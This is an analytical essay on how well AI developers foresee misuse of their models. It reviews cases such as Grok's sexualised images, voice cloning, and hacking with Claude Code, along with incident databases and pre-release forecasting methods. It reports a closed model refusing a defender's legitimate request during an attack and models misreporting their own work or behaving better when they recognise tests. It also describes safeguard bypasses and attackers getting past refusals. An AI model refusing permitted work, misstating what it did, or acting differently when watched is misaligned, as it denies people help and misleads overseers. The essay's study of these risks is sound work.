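The model's developers listed several misuses in its model card, a document that describes a model and its limits. These included impersonating people without their consent, portraying people in demeaning ways, and showing sexual content to people who had not agreed to see it. The last item protects viewers more than the people pictured, but the list as a whole covers fake sexual images of real people. The licence also banned using the model to exploit or harm children.

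Stability AI included a classifier to block unwanted images, but users could switch it off. The only remaining restriction was then the licence, which a company can hardly enforce against anonymous people running a model on their own computers. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported finding more than 20,000 AI-made images on one dark-web forum in a month. It judged nearly 3,000 of those it examined to be illegal images of child sexual abuse.

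In a submission to a US House hearing, Stability AI (2023) defended open release as a way to promote access for all and let developers adapt its models freely. This defense implies that the benefits justified the risk, which is consistent with the company having foreseen the risk and accepted it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had much more control over Grok, which runs on the company's own servers and answers users on the social network X. In late December 2025 users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026).

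CCDH based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had produced. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. It also reports a lower count of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. CCDH's figure for children corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

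CCDH's count of 3 million images included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as fake nudes (The Daily Aus, *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*). CCDH did not examine the original photographs or determine whether anyone had consented (Particle.news, *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*).

xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. It may not have covered a swimwear picture, but it did cover the worst of what followed. After the period CCDH studied, X announced that only paying users could edit images, but The Star found that other users still could. X later said it would block users from making such images in places where they are illegal.

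xAI answered questions about the findings with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies", according to SpaceDaily. Musk wrote in mid-January that he knew of no naked images of children made by Grok, which could be true even if CCDH's estimate is right, because CCDH counted more than nudity. News coverage also quoted an apology in which Grok blamed a failure in safeguards. A user had asked Grok to write it, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out, so it is not evidence of what safeguards xAI had or an admission by the company.

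### Copied voices

ElevenLabs, a start-up that makes artificial voices, opened a test version of its voice generator on January 23, 2023. Any registered user could copy a voice by uploading a sample longer than a minute, according to ForkLog. Within a week, 4chan users had posted clips of voices that sounded like Emma Watson, Joe Rogan and others making racist and abusive remarks. Vice traced the clips to the new product.

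ElevenLabs responded that people were overwhelmingly using the technology well but that it was also seeing more misuse, according to the case's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) reported that by February 1 the company had announced it would stop free users from creating custom voices, ban abusive accounts and launch a tool to detect AI-made audio.

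The ElevenLabs case has no code because news coverage of the launch does not establish whether the company had warned about impersonation. *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI*, by Harrison Dupré, quotes a press release in which the company promised to revolutionise audio storytelling. Outsiders had certainly foreseen the misuse, since criminals had already used a copied voice to commit fraud in 2019. ElevenLabs announced a restriction on free accounts about nine days after launch, so the obstacle to restricting them from the start was probably not technical.

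### Hacking with Claude

The three hacking cases are harder to judge because the developer had done more than write a rule. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. The criminal demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, according to The Japan Times (2025).

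Anthropic had considered this kind of misuse. It tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on hacking tasks before their release in May 2025 and published the results in the models' system card. Two months before the release, it documented a beginner using Claude to build malicious software. It also trained its models to refuse such work and monitored for abuse. The criminal still got past these protections, and Anthropic called the scale of the operation unprecedented, so another scorer could reasonably code the case as underestimated.

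In November 2025, Anthropic said that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. The company already knew that such groups used its models. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, describes a Chinese attacker who had used Claude at nearly every stage of an operation. Anthropic wrote that it had expected these abilities to develop but was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale.

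Independent security researchers questioned that account. They objected that Anthropic had left out the technical evidence such reports normally include, and asked why a capable state group would rely on a commercial service that records what its users do. Only Anthropic has the full records, so outsiders can't check the 80–90% figure. If people did more of the work than Anthropic thought, then Anthropic had underestimated the misuse by less than its account suggests.

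The latest case began on September 25, 2026, when a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack online shops in four countries. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who discovered the campaign, estimated that it cost about $5,000, or $50 per break-in. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. One victim, SharkNinja, said the affected site held only product support information.

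The hacker appeared to be using Claude Code and DeepSeek, an AI from a Chinese developer. By then Anthropic had described a largely automated attack in detail and warned that such attacks could become more frequent. If a Claude model did part of the work, Anthropic had named this kind of misuse beforehand and its safeguards failed. But Claude Code can also run other companies' models, including DeepSeek's, and the news reports do not identify which models the hacker used. They also don't establish what DeepSeek had published about the risk, so DeepSeek's part has not been assigned a code.

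### What incident databases can show

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and then the database's editors must find the report and decide that it fits. If 80% of cases passed each filter independently, about 26% would pass all six. Dramatic harms to English-speaking people who complain publicly are the most likely to get through.

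A rising count of incidents may reflect more misuse or just more reporting. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of reported attacks in which hackers used or probably used AI, has 80 entries for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that public attention to AI brings in more reports of incidents, whether or not harm has increased. But the share of cases in the database in which AI carried out part of the attack itself also rose, from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. Extra attention alone is less likely to explain that change, although journalists may prefer stories about such attacks. Only 57 of the database's 289 entries are supported by two or more independent publishers.

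The entries can also be wrong. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) treats all 3 million Grok images as non-consensual, which CCDH had not established. Nor can each entry be counted as a separate failure, because one product can produce many entries, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes in its study of incidents involving children.

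*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks that developers described in model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, up to July 2024. Malicious use accounted for only 4% of those risks, compared with 17% of the risks described by researchers and more than 22% of the harms in the AI Incident Database.

Developers on that site clearly wrote little about misuse. However, Rao and colleagues did not match each incident with the card for the model involved, so their figures do not show what share of incidents the cards failed to name. For example, a card with one line about fraud and 20 about technical faults would still have named fraud. Many developers had also written nothing, as 52,983 of the 64,116 cards with a section on risks still had the unfilled template.

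In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) took 1,901 incidents and checked whether the company involved had warned about that type of risk in its filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In half the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and still didn't in its next filing.

Companies never disclosed the risk in 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation. A quarter of the fraud incidents without an earlier warning led to one afterwards, which implies that companies had warned in advance in about 44% of cases. For disinformation, surveillance and mass influence, companies never disclosed the risk in 97% of incidents.

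These figures come closest to measuring coverage, but they don't measure foresight at release. Companies write the filings for investors, so they may leave out a misuse they expect if it is unlikely to cost them money. The incidents include accidents as well as misuse. The study also leaves out companies that were privately held, including OpenAI, Anthropic and X.

### What developers' threat reports can show

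Developers can see things that database editors can't, such as what an attacker asked a model to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Some of the attackers worked through access they had stolen from Anthropic's customers.

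Anthropic found that the method of the 2025 spying campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including a lone activist. This is good evidence that misuse can spread from a state group to individuals within a year. The findings don't show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical.

In the misuse cases described in the same report, attackers used Anthropic's ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers), involved the Fable or Mythos-class models that Anthropic had worried about most. Anthropic says the safeguards on these stronger models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking.

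That may be right, but the attackers also had little opportunity. Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two months of the period, and Mythos was available only to selected organisations. At least one criminal, a Russian-speaking hacker, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

Threat reports tend to miss misuse of open models. Stability AI, for example, has no record of what people do with Stable Diffusion on their own machines, so it could not write a report like Anthropic's. Developers that look harder for misuse also find more of it. Four of the six cases here involve hosted services that keep records, and a fifth partly does. Three of the six involve Claude, partly because Anthropic publishes detailed reports. This doesn't mean that people misuse Claude more than other models.

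### How often did developers miss a major misuse?

Developers had named the misuse in all five coded cases. If these cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of major misuses that developers fail to name would be 0% to 52%. If ElevenLabs had not named impersonation, one misuse in six would have gone unnamed, and the interval would be from under 1% to 64%.

As with the three biological attacks, even these ranges are too narrow, because the cases are hand-picked. A misuse that nobody had imagined may also be harder to recognise, which would keep it out of the databases and this sample. Anthropic found the spying campaign because it was already looking for hackers.

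The answer also depends on how specific a warning has to be. None of the documents behind the codes gave a date or a number of victims, so a scorer who required either would count all five cases as misses. A ban in a policy is especially weak evidence of foresight, because companies ban almost everything illegal, whether or not they expect users to try it.

Allmendinger and colleagues tested how much the breadth of the categories matters. They scored the same 1,901 incidents three ways:

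| What counts as a match between warning and incident | Incidents never disclosed |
|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 50% |
| The same one of 7 broad risk areas | 42% |
| Any harm from AI | 26% |

The share of misses falls by almost half even though the companies' warnings are the same. Longer lists of risks also lower the share. On the strictest of these measures, the share never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies added more AI risks to their filings. Companies may have become better at foreseeing harm or may only have listed more risks.

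### Failing to foresee and failing to act

Grok is the clearest case of a company failing to act on a foreseeable misuse. People had been making fake sexual images with AI since 2017, xAI had banned the worst of them, and it could change what its own servers produced. It would have learned almost nothing from a better forecast. Stable Diffusion is a similar case, except that Stability AI publicly argued for accepting the risk.

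Had Anthropic expected attackers to automate so much of their work with Claude by September 2025, it could have watched more closely for that pattern, which might have helped. But stricter safeguards also hinder defenders, who often ask a model for the same things as attackers. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first asked a closed model for help and the model refused, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face then used an open Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to help fight off the attack.

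Companies seldom change what they say about a risk, even after harm occurs. Allmendinger and colleagues found 845 incidents in which the company had disclosed the risk type both before and afterwards. In 45%, the company left the wording unchanged, and in another 44% it made changes that added nothing about that risk. When companies did change their products, they usually did so under pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Meta, for example, shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

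How a developer releases a model also determines whether it can respond to misuse after release. ElevenLabs announced new restrictions within days and X within weeks, after misuse had harmed some people but before it had harmed many others. Stability AI could improve its later models, but it could not take back the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

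## What can tests before release predict?

The amount of misuse after a release depends on how many people try, how often the model helps them and how often that help is enough to cause harm. Tests before release mostly measure how often the model helps, usually under conditions that testers chose to make failure likely.

### What red teams and capability tests measure

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI says it got this result through a special form of access, Daybreak Blue, not the version ordinary users get. The score is a reason to worry about what attackers could do with that access, but it doesn't measure how many would try or succeed.

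*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that red-team exercises usually end once the model produces something harmful, so nobody learns whether a real person could have used it. Red teams also rarely check what the same person could have done with a web search, the comparison that uplift trials make.

Developers also keep sets of difficult prompts, often taken from real conversations in which earlier models responded badly. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 system card that error rates on its set do not represent average use. For example, the share of bad responses to difficult prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4, which would have suggested that the problem was gone. But *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate in real conversations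 fell only from about 13 to 11 per 100,000 responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that an absence of observed failures in tests of the model's own conduct does not establish that the model is reliable.

Models can often recognise a test, too. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will look safer in tests than it is after release.

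### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to forecast the rate of bad responses directly. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses automatically for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody was tracking.
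4. Use another AI model as a grader to count the bad responses in each category. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of bad response.

Nine of the categories concern the model's own conduct, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work it has not done. Findings about such conduct do not forecast misuse, but they helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become less truthful about what it had done, as Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*.

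The other 11 categories cover harmful or forbidden content, and only some of that is misuse. Responses that encourage self-harm, delusions or emotional dependence mainly endanger the user. Sexual or violent content may harm nobody. The remaining six categories are the closest to misuse:

| Bad responses per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
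| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

In five of these six categories, all except harassment, the forecast was closer to the real rate than GPT-5.2's rate was. Four of the six forecasts were too low, and the worst, for extremism, was too low by a factor of about 3.5. Six categories are too few to show that the method works especially well for misuse, particularly since they were grouped after the results were known.

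These rates measure how often the new model gives bad responses, not how many people are harmed. They also don't predict how much people will use it. If the rate halves while use triples, the number of bad responses rises by 50%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. When the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the types of content that OpenAI also tests with difficult prompts, it was correct in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts.

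That comparison is slightly unfair to the difficult prompts. Three of their six wrong predictions were about extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one gave any bad responses, and Williams and colleagues counted these ties as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven of ten. The ties are still a real weakness, though, because a test that never produces a bad response cannot show that bad responses are becoming more common.

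The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. This is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to predict whether a rate will stay just below a limit.

A developer could also assume that each rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat this assumption overall (p = 0.66). Its predictions were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. The result for large changes is encouraging because those matter most, but a developer can't know beforehand which rates will change. A simple rule based on earlier records also rivaled the British species panel's predictions.

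The worst error was a 21-fold underestimate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the software they used for the replay and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. They say they have since fixed the main suspected difference, but a forecast for a later model would better test whether the fix worked.

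The researchers made only some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, so that they could not quietly change it later. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts in April, when the model was already public but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The March forecasts did not beat the assumption of no change either (p = 0.64).

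### What the replay leaves out

Williams and colleagues excluded conversations through the API, the coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Enterprise. They also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. These gaps are serious for forecasting misuse because the hackers who misused Claude in 2025 worked through a coding agent, and someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to use a temporary chat.

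Coding agents are harder to replay because they run programs and change files. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second AI model simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. When the second model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and other records, an AI judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Simulating the tools realistically therefore looks feasible. But the employees were presumably not trying to attack anyone, so their sessions are weak evidence of how criminals would use the same agent.

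Past conversations also cannot contain uses that nobody has tried. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, few people will have asked the predecessor to do it, and those who did may have given up after one failure. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. Claude Mythos Preview made such a jump in hacking ability, so replaying conversations with older Claude models would probably have missed much of what attackers would want from it.

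Like red teams, the replay can miss rare failures. The search for new kinds of bad behaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations was designed to find only those that appeared in at least about 3 of every 100,000 responses. In a billion responses, a problem just below that limit would occur almost 30,000 times. OpenAI recommends traditional tests for risks that are rare but severe.

Outsiders could roughly check a developer's forecast by using public conversations instead of private ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. Nobody has shown that this check works for other companies' models.

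### Extrapolating to rare failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely they are from prompts that come close to causing them. A prompt that gets no harmful answer in a test might get one if someone sent it a million times, and some prompts are much more likely to do so than others. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear.

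Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The numbers here are invented. Among a typical 100 of them, the riskiest has a 1 in 100 million chance of getting a harmful answer. Among all 1,000, the riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Ten times as many prompts has cut the number of zeros in half, from eight to four. If that pattern continues, the developer can forecast the riskiest prompt in a much larger group:

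| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. But the forecast is that users sending 100,000 prompts would find one that causes a failure a tenth of the time.

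Jones and colleagues do this more carefully. They give each prompt a score of −log(−log *p*), where *p* is its chance of getting the harmful answer, so the score rises as *p* does. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each score is, and extend the line to rarer scores. The halving of zeros in the example gives a straight line on this scale.

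One test of the method used AI-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance of a harmful answer. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous errors because they give false reassurance. Across all test sizes, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

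Accuracy to within a factor of ten is impressive for an event nobody has seen, but forecasting was easier in the study than in real life because the simulated attackers did not learn from their failures and the test prompts came from the same source as the prompts being forecast. Jones and colleagues also mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, although they got similar results in a small check where they counted any answer containing a key word.

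The method fails when the large group contains a kind of prompt that the small test lacks. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a new trick that almost always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including one. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would still be a 1 in 10 chance of success, but about two of those prompts would use the trick, so the riskiest would almost certainly succeed. The near misses in the test come from ordinary prompts, so they contain no information about the trick.

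*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found signs of this problem in real conversations. It used WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low. An offensive word is far from serious misuse, but the result shows that the straight line can fail on prompts real people wrote.

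Their remedy is to train the model until its rare failures lie closer to the line, rather than change the forecasting method. In a game in which users try to extract a secret password, this cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it about threefold. But the training needs examples of the rare prompts, so it can't prepare a model for a trick that nobody has seen. Britain's species panel had the same difficulty with species that had never invaded anywhere.

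### Matching new products to past incidents

Other tools help developers think of possible harms. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that compares a planned product with 2,034 past AI incidents, including accidents and misuse. An AI model describes the product by eight features, such as its technology, users and industry. The system then shows the five incidents whose features and descriptions best match the product. Finally, an AI model writes a scenario in which something similar happens with the new product and suggests ways to prevent it.

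For Selzy, an email marketing tool, RiskLens produced a more useful warning than a simpler system that compared only the wording of the descriptions. RiskLens recommended an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters, while the simpler system recommended one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a user.

Tang and colleagues describe several similar tools. Farsight finds incident reports related to the prompt a designer is writing and helps them explore possible uses and harms. AHA! generates examples of how a system could hurt different groups. BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. ExploreGen suggests possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act.

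None of these tools appears to have been scored against harms that happened later. RiskLens comes closest. It was trained on products and incidents up to October 2024, then applied to 150 products from the following 20 months. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated its recommendation above the simpler system's for 85% of them. This shows that RiskLens still gives relevant-looking advice about newer products, but not that any of those products later suffered the harm in question.

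GPT-4o was the judge and had also labelled the training data, so RiskLens may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. It is somewhat reassuring that one of the researchers agreed with the judge on 86% of 50 pairs in an earlier comparison. Twenty-one people who tried RiskLens rated their plans for assessing risk more highly afterwards, but there was no control group, and higher ratings don't necessarily mean the plans were more accurate.

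A proper test would freeze the top five warnings for each product listed by October 2024, then check which products had incidents by June 2026 and whether the warnings had covered them. Tang and colleagues have 9,688 products from the earlier period and 1,688 incidents from the later one. Few small products appear in the news, so there might not be many matches, but even a few dozen would give a first estimate of coverage. Like the weed questionnaire, these tools rely on history and will probably do best with harms that have already happened elsewhere.

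### What limited releases revealed in 2026

A developer can also learn by releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or by giving it to a small group first. By April 2026, Anthropic had already seen Mythos Preview combine several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, to take complete control of a machine. The limited release then showed how numerous serious vulnerabilities were, with Anthropic and about 50 partners using the model to find more than 10,000 by May 22.

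People could not repair the flaws as fast as the model found them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The number of repairs was low partly because the reports were recent, and Anthropic thinks it missed some unannounced repairs. The delay still matters for any forecast of attacks, because attackers can exploit each flaw until someone fixes it and users install the repair, and testing the model alone could not have measured that delay.

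The release also showed that the model often overestimated how serious flaws were. People checked 1,752 open-source flaws that it had rated as serious and found that 91% were real but only 62% were serious.

These findings show what the model can do and how well defenders cope, but they are much weaker evidence about misuse because Anthropic chose partners it trusted. Access to later models has been similarly limited. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a small set of vetted organisations. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request and kept testing it during the preview. In September, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

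The wider release of Fable 5 on June 9 exposed its safeguards to many more people. Three days later, the US government restricted the model because researchers at Amazon had bypassed them. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit, so the bypass that the red teams missed was apparently minor.

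Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor bypass would reach only those. It says this bypass reached only such requests. After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft scores how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

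## What should AI developers take from this record?

A developer can test what a model can do but still has to guess how people will use it. The features that made invasive species easier or harder to predict have rough counterparts in AI, and a developer can check some of them before release.

| Feature of a species | Counterpart in AI | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|
| It had already invaded somewhere else | Someone has misused a similar or weaker model in this way | Well |
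| Many individuals arrived, and often (propagule pressure) | Many people can use the model, cheaply and without much skill | Fairly well, though few users want to do harm |
| Nobody had recorded it outside its native range | The misuse needs an ability that no earlier model had | Partly, because most known AI misuse is an old crime |
| It became dangerous only when it met a new host | The model becomes dangerous only when someone connects it to new tools | Plausible, but little tested |

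A record of earlier misuse is the most useful of these signs. People were making fake sexual images with AI almost five years before Stable Diffusion, and criminals used a copied voice to commit fraud almost four years before ElevenLabs opened its voice generator to the public.

A developer who sees users repeatedly trying and failing to do something harmful should expect some of them to succeed with a later model. Most of the listed species that reached Britain had turned up there before without establishing themselves. Similarly, some people discussed misusing GPT-2 in 2019 but lacked the skill, and others succeeded once models were better and easier to use.

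*Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach* notes that species also spread from places they have already invaded. Attack methods can spread in the same way. Within a year of the 2025 spying campaign, Anthropic was finding the campaign's method among every class of attacker it investigated. Developers therefore need to watch what people do with rival and open models as well as their own. However, a weak model having no record of misuse is little reassurance about a strong one.

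Propagule pressure is harder to apply to AI. Counting the routes by which a species could reach Britain did not help to predict its arrival, and the researchers suggest that future scans use data on how often people import a species and in what numbers. A company that hosts its own model has better data, because it knows how many accounts it has, what users ask for and how many requests its classifiers block.

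Almost all the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its widely available models. Propagule pressure, here the number of users, would predict this, but the restricted models also had stronger safeguards, which could also explain the difference. The number of users matters most for misuse that takes little skill. It is a poor guide to what a state agency or an insider will do. One user can also harm many victims, as when a single hacker with AI agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies.

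A quarter of the species in the global records had no history of invasion elsewhere, and nobody has measured what share of AI misuse is similarly new. The share may be lower for broad kinds of misuse, since most known cases are fraud, extortion, spying or sexual abuse made easier, but it is probably higher for specific methods. Red teams are the best way to look for new methods because, like researchers who plant sentinel trees, they don't depend on past cases.

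A developer should repeat its assessment of a model when it adds a tool, even if the model itself has not changed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools and other systems they connect to it. For example, a model is more useful to a hacker in Claude Code, where it can run programs, than when it can only write text.

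### Where the comparison breaks down

When a developer blocks one method of misuse, attackers can switch to another method or another model. For example, if a developer stops criminals from writing phishing messages with its model, they may use someone else's. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they are predicting misuse of one model or of any model.

AI also changes much faster than the set of species that might reach Britain. Developers launched four new frontier models while Active Site ran its laboratory trial. A list of misuses expected over the next ten years would be out of date long before the decade ended, so a window of six to twelve months makes more sense for most entries.

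The list of possible misuses is open-ended. Britain's panel chose from 591 named species, whereas anyone listing misuses can split "fraud" into a dozen narrower ones or merge them again, which changes both the hit rate and coverage. Researchers have produced a growing number of systematic lists of AI risks, but Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations still do not list misuse scenarios systematically, and describe the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature.

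Finally, a published forecast can change what happens. After the 2013 scan, British officials put the yellow-legged hornet on an alert list, set up surveillance and ran campaigns asking people to report sightings, according to the GB Non-native Species Secretariat (2025). The government has also restricted the import, keeping and release of nine of the 92 listed species, but six of the nine arrived anyway. Officials may have chosen the species most likely to come, so this doesn't show that the restrictions had no effect. But a rule alone did not keep these six species out, just as xAI's usage policy did not stop people from misusing Grok.

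Warnings about AI reach attackers and politicians as well as defenders. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a large shift in the American policy debate after Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April. The Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. This demonstration seems to have influenced officials more than earlier forecasts had.

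### A worked example

If a panel lists 20 possible misuses before a release and the British results carry over exactly, the outcome depends on whether the panel's list resembles a scaled-down version of the whole British list or only its top 20.

| | Like the whole list, scaled down | Like the top 20 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Listed misuses that occur | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Harmful misuses that occur but are not listed | 5 to 10 | 43 to 65 |
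| Unlisted harmful misuses for each listed one that occurs | 0.8 to 1.5 | 3.6 to 5.4 |
| Coverage | 40% to 56% | 16% to 22% |

In Britain, 31 listed species arrived, along with 24 unlisted species that may be harmful and 22 more whose effects are uncertain. That is 0.8 unlisted arrivals for each listed one, or 1.5 if the uncertain species are included. The right-hand column assumes the panel had stopped at 20 species, so it also counts as unlisted the 19 species that arrived from lower down the British list. The shorter list is more accurate but misses far more arrivals.

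The number of misuses that occur would also vary by chance. If each of the 20 independently had the one-in-three chance in the left-hand column, the total would fall between four and ten about 90% of the time. About two would become established if AI misuse also followed the British pattern in that respect.

These figures are an illustration, not a prediction for any real model. Forecasters of AI misuse could do worse because attackers adapt, new abilities appear every few months, and victims may never learn that AI was involved. An equally skilled panel would also see fewer of its forecasts come true within one year than within ten.

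Developers could also do better than the British panel, which made its list only once, because they can test their models, watch how people use them and revise their lists with each release. They had named the kind of misuse in all five of the cases coded earlier, but that result isn't really comparable with the 56% figure because those cases were hand-picked and the categories were broad.

### How to make forecasts worth keeping

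A useful forecast specifies the misuse, the model, the deadline, the evidence that will settle it and a probability. For example, a panel might give a 30% chance that, within 12 months of release, the developer or a government agency will report that someone used the model to steal data from at least ten organisations. This forecast is much easier to score than a warning that cyberattacks could become more frequent.

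The panel should also forecast the attacker, the date and the scale separately, because experts have often predicted the kind of misuse correctly but been wrong about the other three. For example, they expected an anthrax attack, but probably not one by an American government scientist.

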